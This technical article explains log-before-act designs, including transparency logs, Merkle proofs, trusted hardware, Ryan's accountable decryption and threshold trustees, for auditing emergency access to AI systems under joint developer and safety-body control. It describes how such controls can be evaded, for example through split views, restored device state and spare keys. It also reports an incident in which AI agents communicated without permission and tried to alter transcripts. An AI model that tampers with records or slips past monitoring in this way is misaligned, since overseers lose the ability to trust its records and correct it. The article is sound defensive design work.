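# Cryptographically enforced logging before emergency access to AI systems

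## Emergency access, public logs and trusted hardware

Cryptographically enforced logging prevents certain powerful actions on a computer system, such as decrypting sealed data or running an administrator's command on a locked machine, until someone has recorded a request for them in a log that outsiders can inspect. The hardware or software that controls the action first checks a mathematical proof that the request is in the log. Log-before-act is a short name for this rule.

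The rule matters most for emergency access, or an override, which is the exceptional use of a power that normal controls withhold. Hospitals are a familiar case. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) sets out "break-the-glass" access to health records when a patient's explicit consent is unavailable. Every override is open to audit, and only the smallest relevant set of records is released. In *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency, Hicks (2023) justifies such exceptions on the grounds that a strict security mechanism is useless if it blocks medical data that doctors need immediately. But exceptions can also make misuse easy to hide, so much depends on the override record, the log entry that shows who asked for emergency access, to what, when and for what stated reason.

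### A sealed AI system under joint control

Suppose a developer and an outside safety body jointly control a sealed AI system. The model's weights, the safety body's confidential test questions and the record of the system's activity are all encrypted, and opening any of them normally requires both parties' approval. One night the developer's engineers notice the system sending data to an address they do not recognise. They want to decrypt the activity record at once but cannot reach anyone at the safety body, so they use an emergency override key that lets either party open the system alone. The next morning, the safety body wants to know whether the engineers also opened the test questions, and whether anyone at the developer had used the key before when there was no emergency.

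Joint control of this kind has a real precedent, though the emergency is invented. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outside bodies, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test a Gemini model on hardware that hid the model from the testers and the test questions from Google. Under the procedure described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), code runs only after both parties have approved it, and the only extra power held by the party that launches the machine is to switch it off. An earlier trial between Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used public stand-ins for the secret material. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that each side in that trial could also approve or deny every necessary computation.

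The Google procedure lets one party stop the system, but it does not let one party open the other's material in an emergency. No publicly known deployed system requires proof of inclusion in a public log before allowing emergency access to an AI system. Any claim about how the general designs would work for the developer and the safety body is therefore inferred from how those designs work elsewhere.

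### Ordinary audit logs

An ordinary audit log would serve the safety body poorly because the developer under scrutiny writes it and can usually change it later. The developer's server decrypts the file and records this, often afterwards, in another file on the same server. AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions through software tools) commonly have even weaker records. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

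Signatures and chained hashes make later edits to such a log visible, but they don't reveal events that were never recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows a distinction from auditing standards between occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, and completeness, which means that every event was recorded. Evidence of occurrence is not evidence of completeness. To check for completeness, Zhao proposes comparing the agent's log with a record that someone else keeps, such as the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

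Decryption often has no such gateway. Ryan (2017) observes in *Making Decryption Accountable* that nobody can detect whether a person who holds both an encrypted file and its key has decrypted the file. If the developer's engineers hold the override key as an ordinary file, the safety body has nothing to check their log against.

Sending fingerprints of the records to an outside party soon after each event is a partial improvement. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes this for AI agents, so that an auditor can later check whether a human approval came before the action it was meant to authorise. The proposal draws on the Hugging Face incident, in which investigators found that AI agents had communicated without permission and tried to spoof or alter transcripts. According to the paper, outside fingerprints would not have prevented the communication, and they protect only records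 that the system captured and sent out before any tampering.

An otherwise well-guarded system can have looser rules for emergencies. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, a human operator can sign an emergency request, which the broker carries out if the signature is valid and a separate emergency policy allows it. Every override raises an alert and is permanently recorded in a ledger. That is a serious audit requirement, but none of these stated rules requires the broker to wait for the ledger entry before carrying out the request.

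In its strict form, log-before-act adds that wait by requiring the requester to enter the request in the log and obtain proof that it is there before the act can proceed. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies a related rule to AI agents, under which an action that cannot be tied to recorded evidence does not execute. The design assumes that attackers cannot compromise the evidence store. Certificate Transparency, a scheme of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has a looser rule. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) allows browsers to insist on a signed timestamp from a log before they accept a certificate. The timestamp is a receipt for the submission, and checking that the certificate actually reached the log can happen later, so browsers need not wait.

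### What the rule guarantees

The property requires that every privileged act be preceded by a matching entry in the log. The log may also contain entries with no matching act.

"Earlier" refers to the order of events, so a device doesn't need to know the time of day to establish that a request was in the log before the device decrypted anything. A time written in a log entry is only as reliable as the clock or person that supplied it.

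The safeguard also depends on what counts as a "matching" entry. An entry reading "emergency access, system 4" would match any use of the override key that night. If the entry contains a fingerprint of the encrypted activity record, it matches only the opening of that record, so it cannot cover the opening of the test questions. Zhao describes a similar problem at an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. For one message, the agent's log holds a confirmation under an employee's name, but the email still breaks the policy because the authorisation server holds no approval tied to that recipient and that attachment.

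Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) state the property in a form that suits the safety body's position in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*. If an honest party encrypts a secret and anyone else later learns it, the honest party will see the decryption request for that secret, provided it can reach the log and the log's proofs check out. They verified a protocol of this kind with ProVerif, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. A party that cannot reach the log, or that receives inconsistent data, should assume that decryption has happened. The result also assumes that the trustees, the parties or devices that hold the decryption key or shares of it, use them only when the logging condition is met. A spare copy of the override key would defeat the whole arrangement, because its holder could decrypt files without logging a request. A saved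 copy of a file's decrypted contents would defeat it for that file.

Even where the property holds, a log entry does not prove that the act took place. The engineers might log their request, reach the safety body by phone a minute later and never use the proof. The safety body should read the entry as a record that someone had permission to act, whether or not they used it.

A log entry also doesn't prove that the access was justified, because the stated reason is whatever the requester typed. Ryan states that his protocol guarantees only that users can detect decryptions. He leaves separate access controls to determine who may request a decryption and in what circumstances. A developer could comply fully with log-before-act while opening the test questions every week and giving the reason as "urgent maintenance".

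Finally, a log entry does not prove that anyone reviewed it. Hicks collects evidence that publication alone is a weak form of oversight. One study he cites found that accountability weakened when English local authorities had to publish datasets instead of undergoing formal audits. The safety body would need staff who read the log and some power to act on what they find.

### How a short proof can cover a long log

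The device that holds the override key has to verify that a request is in the log, and it should be able to do so without storing the whole log or trusting the log keeper. A transparency log makes this possible. It is an append-only record whose readers can check cryptographically that entries are present and that nobody has altered the history.

The usual construction is a Merkle tree, which relies on a hash function. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes. The log keeper hashes each entry to make a leaf of the tree, hashes neighbouring leaves together in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value remains, called the root hash. The root hash commits to the whole content of the log at that moment. Laurie and colleagues put one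 byte in front of the data when hashing a leaf and a different byte when hashing a pair, so that no one can pass off an inner part of the tree as an entry.

In this example, the log has seven entries, numbered 0 to 6, and the developer's override request arrives as entry 7. In the diagram, L7 is the hash of entry 7, N6–7 is the hash covering entries 6 and 7, and so on.

```
                    root of 8 entries
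                   /                 \
               N0–3                   N4–7
              /    \                 /    \
          N0–1      N2–3         N4–5      N6–7
          /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
         L0  L1    L2  L3       L4  L5    L6  L7
```

The log keeper can now produce an inclusion proof (Ryan's term is a proof of presence), a short list of hashes showing that entry 7 is in the log with this root hash. The list has three items: L6, N4–5 and N0–3. The device already has the request, so it computes L7 itself. Writing H for the hash of a pair, it then calculates:

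- N6–7 = H(L6, L7)
- N4–7 = H(N4–5, N6–7)
- root = H(N0–3, N4–7)

If the last value equals the log's root hash, the request is in the log. The device never needed entries 0 to 6.

If the device made only that check, the developer could easily cheat it by starting a new log with the override request as its only entry, obtaining a valid inclusion proof, and deleting the log after the decryption. The device must therefore also verify that the current log continues the one it last checked. To do this, it keeps the previous root hash and requests a consistency proof (Ryan's proof of extension), a short list of hashes showing that the newer log only adds to the older one.

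For the step from seven entries to eight, the consistency proof has four items: L6, L7, N4–5 and N0–3. In the older tree entry 6 had no neighbour, so L6 paired directly with N4–5. The device uses the list to calculate both roots:

- old root = H(N0–3, H(N4–5, L6))
- new root = H(N0–3, H(N4–5, H(L6, L7)))

The first must equal the root hash in the device's memory, and the second must equal the root hash that came with the request. If the log keeper had secretly rewritten entry 3, N0–3 would have a different value. A proof containing the new value would not reproduce the old root, and a proof containing the old value would not reproduce the new root.

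These proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree, and each level adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A million is slightly less than 2^20 (1,048,576), so an inclusion proof for a log of about a million entries needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a Merkle log of AI agents' actions on personal computers and reports inclusion proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which matches the expected 14 hashes. Proof size is therefore not an obstacle in the scenario's emergency, though reaching the log may be.

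### Split views

Both proofs can be valid even if the safety body never learns of the override request. This can happen through a split view, in which a log keeper shows different readers, or a reader and a device, different versions of the log. In the example, the log keeper could give the device a version of the seven-entry log with the override request added as entry 7, and give the safety body a version with a routine software update as entry 7. Both versions only add to the same seven entries, so each passes its consistency check. Their root hashes differ, but neither the device nor the safety body can detect this from its own copy alone.

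Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem for Certificate Transparency. They conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party unless further mechanisms are added, which their document does not cover. Cheval and colleagues state that their protocol needs no trust in the log keeper. The two positions are compatible because the trustees in this protocol sign the latest root hash they have seen, and a reader can compare that hash with their own. Every design needs some such comparison. Witnesses, independent parties that check and sign root hashes, can also provide it.

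### Trusted hardware

The discussion so far assumes that the device behaves as promised. The safety body needs some reason to believe this, particularly if the device is in the developer's own data centre. Many designs rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. Trask and colleagues, who call this an "enclave", explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. When the protected area starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything the area holds in memory, so an operator who inspects the memory finds only ciphertext. They say the protection fails if the operator and the manufacturer collude, or if the chip's secrets leak.

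Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a TEE is running. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A remote party includes a random number in the exchange so that nobody can replay an old statement. It then checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects. The safety body could use this to confirm that the software guarding the override key contains the logging check.

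A matching hash identifies the software but does not show that it is sound. For that, someone has to read the source code, and others have to be able to rebuild it and get the same hash. Trask and colleagues acknowledge several ways in which the Google pilot fell short. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the guest operating system. The Gemini software included proprietary code that the testers could not fully inspect, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, one of the outside partners, knowingly accepted this gap. Google owned the model under test, and its own services signed and verified the attestation reports. A safety body that used the same arrangement to police overrides would have to trust the developer for part of the evidence about that developer.

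A TEE loses its memory when it stops, so it must save any data it will need later to ordinary storage. Sealed state is data that a TEE encrypts for outside storage so that only the intended software can decrypt it. The key may come from the chip or from a separate service that first checks an attestation. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), for example, the key to stored conversations goes only to software that has the expected hash and is bound to the right log.

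For log-before-act, the important sealed state is the last root hash the device received. Sealing hides the hash and prevents anyone from forging it, but an old sealed copy is still genuine. If the operator restores the copy from before the override, the device no longer has a record of the eight-entry log and will accept a different entry 7. Designers often address this with a monotonic counter, a protected number that can only go up, which lets the device distinguish the newest saved state from older ones.

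### Four questions for each design

With an ordinary audit log, the developer in the scenario holds the key, keeps the log and decides who reads it, and the safety body has to trust the developer on every point. Designs for log-before-act divide these roles in different ways, and the same four questions apply to each of them:

1. Who holds the key? If one engineer can use it without the device, the logging rule has no force.
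2. Who keeps the log? The log keeper may be able to show a split view, or to block an urgent request by refusing to record it.
3. Who reads the log? The safety body must be able to reach it, understand the entries well enough to recognise its own material, and compare its root hash with the one the device used.
4. What must be trusted? The answer may include a chip manufacturer, the authors of the software, a majority of the trustees, or the assumption that nobody can return the device to an earlier state.

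## A device that decrypts only logged requests: Ryan's 2017 protocol

Ryan introduces his protocol with a story from his teens. He wanted to go out in the evening without telling his parents where he was going, but they wanted something to give the police if he didn't return. So he left his plans at home in a sealed envelope. If he came back on time, he could take the envelope back and see that nobody had opened it. *Making decryption accountable (Transcript of discussion)* (2017) records him telling the same story at a security workshop in Cambridge.

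Encryption has no equivalent of the torn paper. Decryption calculates the original data from a ciphertext (the encrypted form of the data) and a key. It changes neither, and anyone who has copies of both can do it on a computer that nobody else can observe. Handing the ciphertext back proves nothing, because the holder may have kept a copy. Ryan concludes that a hardware device has to guard the key and control its use.

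He sets four requirements for accountable decryption:

- Users encrypt data with a public key, *ek*.
- A decrypting agent can decrypt the data without any help from the users.
- Each decryption unavoidably creates evidence that the users can reach, and nobody can suppress or discard it without detection.
- By examining the evidence, the users learn something about the decryptions.

The protocol suits emergencies because the decrypting agent needs no help from the users. In the joint-control scenario, the engineers could open the activity record while everyone at the safety body was asleep. No one has to decide in advance which files an emergency might involve. Ryan makes a similar point about financial investigations, where suspects often become clear only after the transactions have taken place. However, the safety body has no veto. Ryan's requirements also leave out one property of the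 envelope, which is that his parents could give up the chance of ever reading his plans by returning it unopened.

### The device and its checks

The device stores a secret signing key, *sk*; the secret decryption key, *dk*, that matches *ek*; and the root hash of the log as the device last saw it, which Ryan calls H. (In the tree example above, H stood for the hash of a pair.) Neither key leaves the device, which offers only two services: decrypting logged requests and signing its current root hash. Cheval and colleagues, who use the same two services, explain that a device this simple is easier to trust.

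The device should also generate the keys itself. If the developer generated *dk* elsewhere and loaded it, the developer could keep a copy. *Secure Programming with Intel SGX and Novel Applications* (Severinsen, 2017) describes a prototype developed with Ryan and based on SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. The device generates both key pairs when it first starts. In the full design, its attestation statement also includes a fingerprint of the two public keys, so users can check that *ek* belongs to a device running the expected software before they encrypt anything.

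A decryption then proceeds as follows:

1. The requester obtains H from the device.
2. The requester enters R, a set of decryption requests, in the log.
3. The log keeper supplies the new root hash, H′, an inclusion proof for R, called π, and a consistency proof from H to H′, called ρ.
4. The requester submits (R, H′, π, ρ) to the device.
5. The device checks both proofs. If they are valid, it decrypts the ciphertexts in R and replaces H with H′. Otherwise it refuses.

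The device never has to contact the log, because the requester supplies everything the device needs except H, which it already stores. Large batches are also practical because, as Severinsen notes, *n* requests need *n* inclusion proofs but only one consistency proof.

### The engineers' override

Ryan's paper does not discuss AI systems, so applying it to the scenario is an inference. Suppose that only the device can decrypt the activity record and the test questions, and that the log has seven entries, as in the earlier diagram. The engineers submit a request containing a hash of the encrypted activity record, their names and their reason. The request becomes entry 7. They get the new root hash and the two proofs from the log keeper and give these to the device with the encrypted record.

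In Severinsen's design, the device itself hashes the submitted ciphertext and looks for that hash in the inclusion proof. If the engineers submitted the encrypted test questions with the proofs for the activity record, the hashes would not match and the device would refuse to decrypt them. To show what a weak hash function would allow, Severinsen describes a doctor who is expected to look only at a patient's allergies. If the doctor could reformat the allergy entry until its hash matched that of the mental health entry, the doctor could open the mental health entry while the log appeared to show a second look at the allergies.

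The order of the last steps also matters. In Ryan's description, the device decrypts and then updates H. In Severinsen's, it updates H, saves its new state to storage, and then decrypts. If the power fails partway through Severinsen's sequence, the engineers have a log entry but no decrypted file, and they can try again. In Ryan's sequence, a power failure after decryption but before the device saves the new H could leave them with the file and a device that restarts with the old H and no record of their request.

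The checks do not require a log entry to be new. An old request stays in every later version of the log, so a requester can obtain an up-to-date inclusion proof for it and have the device decrypt the same ciphertext again. Severinsen considers repeat requests unimportant, because whoever received the data the first time could have kept it. They matter slightly more to the safety body, because an engineer's entry from one night would let a colleague open the same record months later without adding a second name to the log. A stricter device could refuse any request that was already in the log it last saw, but a power failure at the wrong moment would force the engineers to log a new request.

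Severinsen's prototype had two versions, neither of which implemented the whole design. One, written in Go, checked proofs from a separate logging service before decrypting, but ran without hardware protection. The SGX version generated keys and decrypted data, but did not check the proofs first because a library for their data format was difficult to fit into the protected area. Neither version could save and restore its state, and neither implemented remote attestation. The prototype is therefore evidence that the steps fit together, but it did not show protected hardware enforcing them. Cheval and colleagues reported in 2023 that a company had begun building products based on these ideas.

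### When the device follows another branch

Ryan says the protocol as described so far is insecure, because the log keeper could create a split view. It could maintain two branches of the log, showing the device the one with the override and the safety body the one with the routine software update.

Signed receipts from the log keeper do not solve this problem. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis of the public logs for website certificates, tests whether a log that has issued a receipt for a certificate will later confirm that it holds the entry. It finds that a log with a dishonest operator may not, and that a log with an honest operator is guaranteed to do so only after the delay allowed for adding new entries.

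Readers of certificate logs can look for split views by exchanging the root hashes they have received, a method known as gossip. Ryan considers gossip insufficient for his protocol because the device cannot reliably take part. Under Severinsen's assumptions about the attacker, whoever runs the machine can read, change, delay or block every message the device sends. The safety body could compare root hashes with every other reader and find that they all match, while the device followed a branch that none of them had seen.

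*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes using trusted code to maintain the latest state of the log, as an alternative to comparisons between outside parties. Ryan's device already stores the root hash of the branch it follows, but users need a way to learn that hash without relying on the log keeper's word.

### A signature on the current root hash

The device's second service provides this. A user supplies a value, *v*, and the device returns Sign_sk(*v*, H), its signature on both *v* and its stored root hash, H. Anyone can check the signature with the published verification key.

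The value *v* prevents the developer from reusing an old signature. If the device signed H alone, the developer could save a signature from the day before the override and present it the next morning. Ryan therefore requires a value that nobody could have predicted but that anyone can verify as current. He suggests combining random numbers from all the users, or using the date and that day's closing value on an international stock exchange. In Severinsen's version, the user sends the device a random number. Severinsen also suggests a shared random number that changes daily, such as the one specified by the Tor Project, which develops anonymity software.

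These options differ in how recent they prove the signature to be. If the safety body sends a random number at nine in the morning, the device must have signed after nine, so the signed root hash reflects every decryption up to that time. A stock exchange's closing value proves only that the device signed after the market closed. If the engineers used the override later that evening, the safety body would have to wait for the next day's signature to be sure of seeing it. But with a public value, one published signature can serve every user.

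Suppose the safety body sends its random number the morning after the override. The device signs the root hash of its eight-entry branch, which differs from the root hash of the eight-entry log that the safety body has seen. The log keeper cannot produce a consistency proof between the two because they have different entries in the same position. Adding more entries would not reconcile them, since the device accepts only additions to the branch containing the override, and the safety body accepts only additions to the log it has seen. A single check at any later date therefore exposes the split, unless someone has restored the device to an earlier H in the meantime. This meets Ryan's aim of detection, although it does not stop the engineers from decrypting on the night of the override.

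The two root hashes can differ without any cheating, because the log may have gained entries since the device last decrypted anything, leaving the device's H out of date. Ryan's users check for this by asking for a consistency proof between the two hashes. Severinsen's version requires the hashes to be identical. That could work for a log that serves a single device, but it would raise a false alarm whenever someone logged a request and never submitted it to the device.

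Ryan's check can show that a logged request has not yet been used, which the log alone cannot show. If the engineers log their request but never submit it to the device, the log has eight entries but the device signs the seven-entry root hash. The device cannot have accepted a proof that included entry 7, so the engineers had not yet used their permission to open the record when the device signed. This conclusion also fails if someone has restored an earlier H.

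Cheval and colleagues formally verified both services, but they modeled the stored root hash as a private memory cell that an attacker cannot reset. Their proof therefore assumes that the device never returns to an earlier state.

### If the user gets no answer

Ryan accepts that decryptions can take place without the knowledge of a user who is denied access to the log or the device, although the user will know about the denial. He advises such users to assume that the agreement on accountability has broken down. Cheval and colleagues go further and recommend presuming that decryption has taken place. Without a presumption of either kind, a developer that had secretly opened the test questions would be better off blocking the safety body's check than answering it.

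The presumption guides what the user should do next, but it is not proof of wrongdoing, since the device may have lost power. Severinsen points out that the user cannot stop someone who already holds ciphertexts from decrypting them. The user can stop sharing new data or, if they have shared only the keys to data they still hold, encrypt that data again under new keys. The safety body would probably have to retire its test questions and write new ones. Because that is expensive and Ryan's protocol sets no time limit, the safety body would want to agree with the developer in advance on how long a silence counts as a refusal.

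### What the log entries reveal

Ryan leaves open how detailed the evidence should be. In one of Ryan's two examples, a log entry contains a hash of the decrypted ciphertext. Users who keep hashes of everything they have encrypted can search the log for them and learn exactly which items someone has asked to decrypt. The hash reveals very little to readers who don't have the ciphertext.

Alternatively, a log entry can contain a unique value that represents the ciphertext but that users cannot link to it, such as the hash of a re-encryption. Re-encryption produces a different ciphertext with the same contents, so its hash matches nothing the users have kept. Users can count the decrypted ciphertexts but cannot tell which ones were decrypted.

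A count may be the better choice for surveillance. Ryan mentions UK legislation that lets government agencies obtain information about private communications but requires them to do so in a necessary and proportionate way. A verifiable count would let citizens judge the scale of the surveillance, whereas entries that identified each ciphertext could warn a suspect. Such entries may suit elections better, because the officials who hold the decryption key should decrypt only the final result, and a voter would want to know if anyone had decrypted their ballot.

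The safety body also needs each log entry to identify the ciphertext that was decrypted. Suppose the developer says its engineers opened only the activity record, and the log shows one decryption. If the log only counts decryptions, it would look the same had the engineers opened the test questions instead. Two entries would show that the developer had left out a decryption, but the safety body still couldn't tell whether its own material had been opened.

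Entries that hide the ciphertext are also harder for the device to check. It can easily hash a ciphertext and compare the result with the log, but the hash of a re-encryption depends on the random data used to produce it. The requester might have to supply that data so the device could repeat the calculation. Ryan's paper does not specify this step.

An override record should include more than the file's identity. Severinsen imagines a phone-finding service whose log also shows the requester's username, internet address, the time and, optionally, a reason. These details would help the safety body, but Severinsen's device looks only for the hash of the ciphertext, so it would still decrypt the file if the name were false or the reason were blank. If the two parties want to require those details, the device has to check them too.

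### Using a key and releasing it

In Ryan's design, the device uses *dk* internally and outputs only the decrypted data, so the engineers need ten logged requests to open ten different files. If the device instead released *dk* after one logged request, whoever received the key could open any past or future file encrypted with *ek* without adding another entry to the log. Someone who extracted *dk* through a hardware flaw could do the same without any log entry.

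A smaller version of this problem can arise even when *dk* stays inside the device. Public-key encryption is usually suitable only for small amounts of data, and Severinsen's device accepts ciphertexts of just 384 bytes. To protect a large file, people usually encrypt it with a random file key, which both encrypts and decrypts, and then encrypt the file key with *ek*. The device decrypts only the file key, which the requester takes away and uses to open the file elsewhere.

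If every file has its own key, one log entry still corresponds to one file, but the activity record in the scenario keeps growing. If the AI system keeps encrypting new activity with the same key, one night's override would let the engineers read every later day's activity as well, and the log would still show one entry. If the developer also used that key for the test questions, that entry would cover both. The safety body should insist on separate keys for separate material, and on a new key for the activity record at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. Each log entry would then cover only a limited and known amount of data.

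Some systems release keys by design. The key service described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) gives decryption keys only to programs specified in an access policy, which the operator must publish in a transparency log. Those programs run inside trusted execution environments, and outsiders can inspect their source code. Such a system relies on the program that receives a key to handle the data properly. Ryan's device doesn't rely on any other program to protect *dk*, but it has no control over what the engineers do with the decrypted record.

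### Who may ask, and who builds the device

As specified, the device will decrypt for anyone who submits a logged request with valid proofs. An intruder who could write to the log and reach the device could open the activity record as easily as the engineers. The log would expose the intrusion afterwards but would not prevent it. Ryan leaves restrictions on who may decrypt to separate access controls, which would also have to govern how recipients treat the data. Cheval and colleagues mention proper authentication of requests as a possible extension. For an emergency override, the device could require a digital signature from one of a few named engineers. The safety body would then have better evidence of who made the request than a typed name.

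Ryan also leaves open who should manufacture the device and how people can be sure that it behaves as specified. The safety body needs the device to refuse unlogged requests, and the engineers need it to work when they have followed the rules. Ryan says the answer depends on how sensitive the data is, and suggests that an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect could build the device together.

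Severinsen's use of ordinary Intel processors avoids special hardware but requires a great deal of trust in Intel. When Severinsen wrote in 2017, only an Intel service could verify SGX attestation statements, so Intel could have vouched for a forged one, for example under pressure from law enforcement. Cheval and colleagues propose instead that organisations such as charities and foundations could run the software, each holding only a share of the key.

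Whoever hosts the device also has power over it, even if someone else built it. Severinsen warns that deleting the device's saved state would destroy its keys and make everything encrypted with *ek* permanently unreadable. A developer hosting the device could hide the contents of the activity record by switching off the device and deleting that state, without needing a log entry.

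## Sharing the key among trustees who check the log

Anyone who extracts the key from Ryan's single device can decrypt every file, and if the device breaks, the files can no longer be decrypted. Threshold decryption reduces both risks by dividing the key among several trustees, which may be organisations, servers or hardware modules. In an *m*-of-*n* arrangement, *n* trustees each hold a share of the key, and any *m* of them can decrypt a file together, but fewer than *m* cannot.

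### A 3-of-5 example

Suppose the developer and the safety body appoint five trustees: themselves, a university, a charity and a commercial firm that looks after keys. They set the threshold at three.

The usual way to split the key is Shamir secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It hides the key in a formula. If the key is 7, the formula might be f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x², where 3 and 2 are random numbers. Trustee 1 receives f(1) = 12, and the others receive 21, 34, 51 and 72. The key is f(0), which no trustee receives. Three points determine a formula of this type, so trustees 1, 2 and 3 could recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two points are consistent with every possible key, so two trustees learn nothing about it. (Real systems use remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes that last statement exact.)

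The trustees can decrypt a file without ever putting the key back together. In ElGamal encryption, a common public-key method, decryption involves raising a number from the ciphertext, *c*, to the power of the key. Trustees 1, 2 and 3 return *c*^12, *c*^21 and *c*^34, and the requester combines them:

(*c*^12)^3 × (*c*^21)^−3 × *c*^34 = *c*^(36 − 63 + 34) = *c*^7

The result decrypts only this ciphertext. A dealer who handed out the shares would still know the key, but the trustees can avoid needing one by running a protocol that gives each of them a share of a key nobody has seen.

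When decryption requires three of five trustees, three would have to collude to decrypt a file without a log entry. Three absences would block emergency access, since only two trustees would remain. In general, when decryption requires *m* of *n* trustees, *m* trustees can break the logging rule and *n* − *m* + 1 absences can stop decryption.

| Threshold | Colluding trustees who can decrypt without a log entry | Absent trustees who can block an emergency |
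|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to six, so each additional trustee needed for collusion means one fewer is needed to block access. If each trustee were unreachable one night in ten, independently of the others, a 3-of-5 arrangement would fail on fewer than one night in a hundred, and a 5-of-5 arrangement would fail on about two nights in five.

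The International Association for Cryptologic Research required all three of its trustees to help decrypt the results of its 2025 election, so that no two could collude. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee lost his key and the association had to void the election. CyberMaterial reports that future elections will need only two of the three key shares, so two colluding trustees will be able to decrypt votes.

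These counts assume that the trustees are independent. If three of the five rent servers from the same cloud company, one dishonest administrator there may be able to act as all three, and one outage may take all three offline. The 3-of-5 arrangement also gives the safety body no veto, because the developer can decrypt with the help of any two other trustees. The safety body still benefits, because any decryption requires at least two organisations besides the developer, and each of them should refuse if the request is not in the log.

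### What each trustee stores and checks

Cheval and colleagues use the term "transparent decryption" for this combination of trustees and a log. Each trustee is an automatic process that works like Ryan's device. It stores a root hash, a signing key and its share of the decryption key, and it checks the same two proofs before returning its part of a decryption.

Each of the five trustees stores a root hash, and these hashes will often differ because only three trustees need to take part in any one decryption. The requester may therefore need a different consistency proof for each trustee.

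This also gives the log keeper a new way to create a split view. It could show three trustees a branch of the log containing the override and show the other two the branch that the safety body reads. If the safety body asked only those two for signed root hashes, the hashes would match its own branch. The safety body needs signatures from three trustees, because any three of the five include at least one who helped with the decryption. In general, if decryption takes *m* of *n* trustees, the safety body needs *n* − *m* + 1 signatures.

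A dishonest trustee could help with the hidden decryption and then sign the root hash of the public branch. To guard against one such trustee, the safety body needs four signatures, and to guard against two it needs all five. If three trustees are dishonest, no number of signatures is enough, because they can decrypt without any log. These counts are inferred from the design. The formal model by Cheval and colleagues leaves out threshold decryption and lets one trustee decrypt alone.

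### What ProVerif proved

Cheval and colleagues split their proof into two parts. When they gave ProVerif the log and the protocol together, it often failed to finish, even when the log used a simpler structure than a Merkle tree.

The first part concerns only the log. It establishes seven properties, which include the following:

- A valid inclusion proof exists for an entry exactly when the entry is in the log.
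- If one state of the log extends a second, and the second extends a third, then the first extends the third.
- An entry that is in the log at one point is still there after the log has grown.
- Two logs with the same root hash have the same entries.

ProVerif proved all seven properties for Merkle trees and for a plain hash chain. The second part assumes these properties, so its result applies to any log that has them.

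In the second part, the attacker controls the network, the log and the party requesting decryption. A user encrypts a fresh secret and publishes the ciphertext, R. A monitoring process, which also knows the secret, waits until that secret appears in public. It then sends the trustee a new random number, *v*, and receives a signature on *v* and the trustee's current root hash, *h*. The theorem is:

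AfterSeeingSecret(R, *h*) ⇒ there is a proof π such that verify_pp(π, R, *h*)

The left side means the monitor has seen the secret and then received *h*. The right side means a valid inclusion proof exists for R in the log with root hash *h*. In the scenario, if the test questions leak and the safety body then receives a signed root hash, the request to decrypt them must be in the log that the hash represents. The theorem covers any number of decryptions and users.

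Much of the proof depends on the order of events. The modeled trustee keeps a count of its decryptions alongside its root hash. A supporting result shows that if the trustee signs *v* when the count is *i*, it accepted the request for the leaked secret at some earlier count, *j* < *i*. Without that result, ProVerif could not rule out the trustee signing first and decrypting later. With the proof split this way, the protocol models take about two seconds to check on an ordinary laptop.

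### What the proof leaves out

ProVerif's proofs are symbolic, meaning they treat encryption, signatures and hash functions as perfect. In the model, an attacker can read an encrypted message only with the right key, and two different inputs never have the same hash. The model also leaves out bugs in the trustee's software and attacks that learn part of a key by measuring a chip's power use. The proof is good evidence that the protocol has no logical gap, but it does not test any particular device or program.

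The model also treats each secret as a new random value that nobody could guess. A safety body's test questions are easier to guess. An engineer might think of the same question independently or find a similar one in a published test. The safety body would then see that the developer knew its "secret" and find no matching log entry, although nobody had cheated.

The model also leaves out the power failure described earlier, after which a device restarts with its old root hash. If a trustee in the model stops halfway through a decryption, its memory cell stays empty and it never signs anything again, so the user at least notices that it has stopped signing.

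Cheval and colleagues mention another possible extension that would prevent trustees from learning anything about a request or its result. The basic protocol does not guarantee this, so a charity acting as trustee might learn which files the developer was opening. The developer might object to that even if the charity never saw the contents.

### SafetyPin: thousands of hardware trustees

*SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020) applies a similar rule to encrypted phone backups, which people recover with a short PIN. Phone companies already protect these backups with hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that store keys. A phone typically encrypts its backup key so that any one of five HSMs can recover it, as in the first row of the table above. The key can still be recovered if some of the HSMs fail, but a single compromised HSM can expose millions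 of users' keys.

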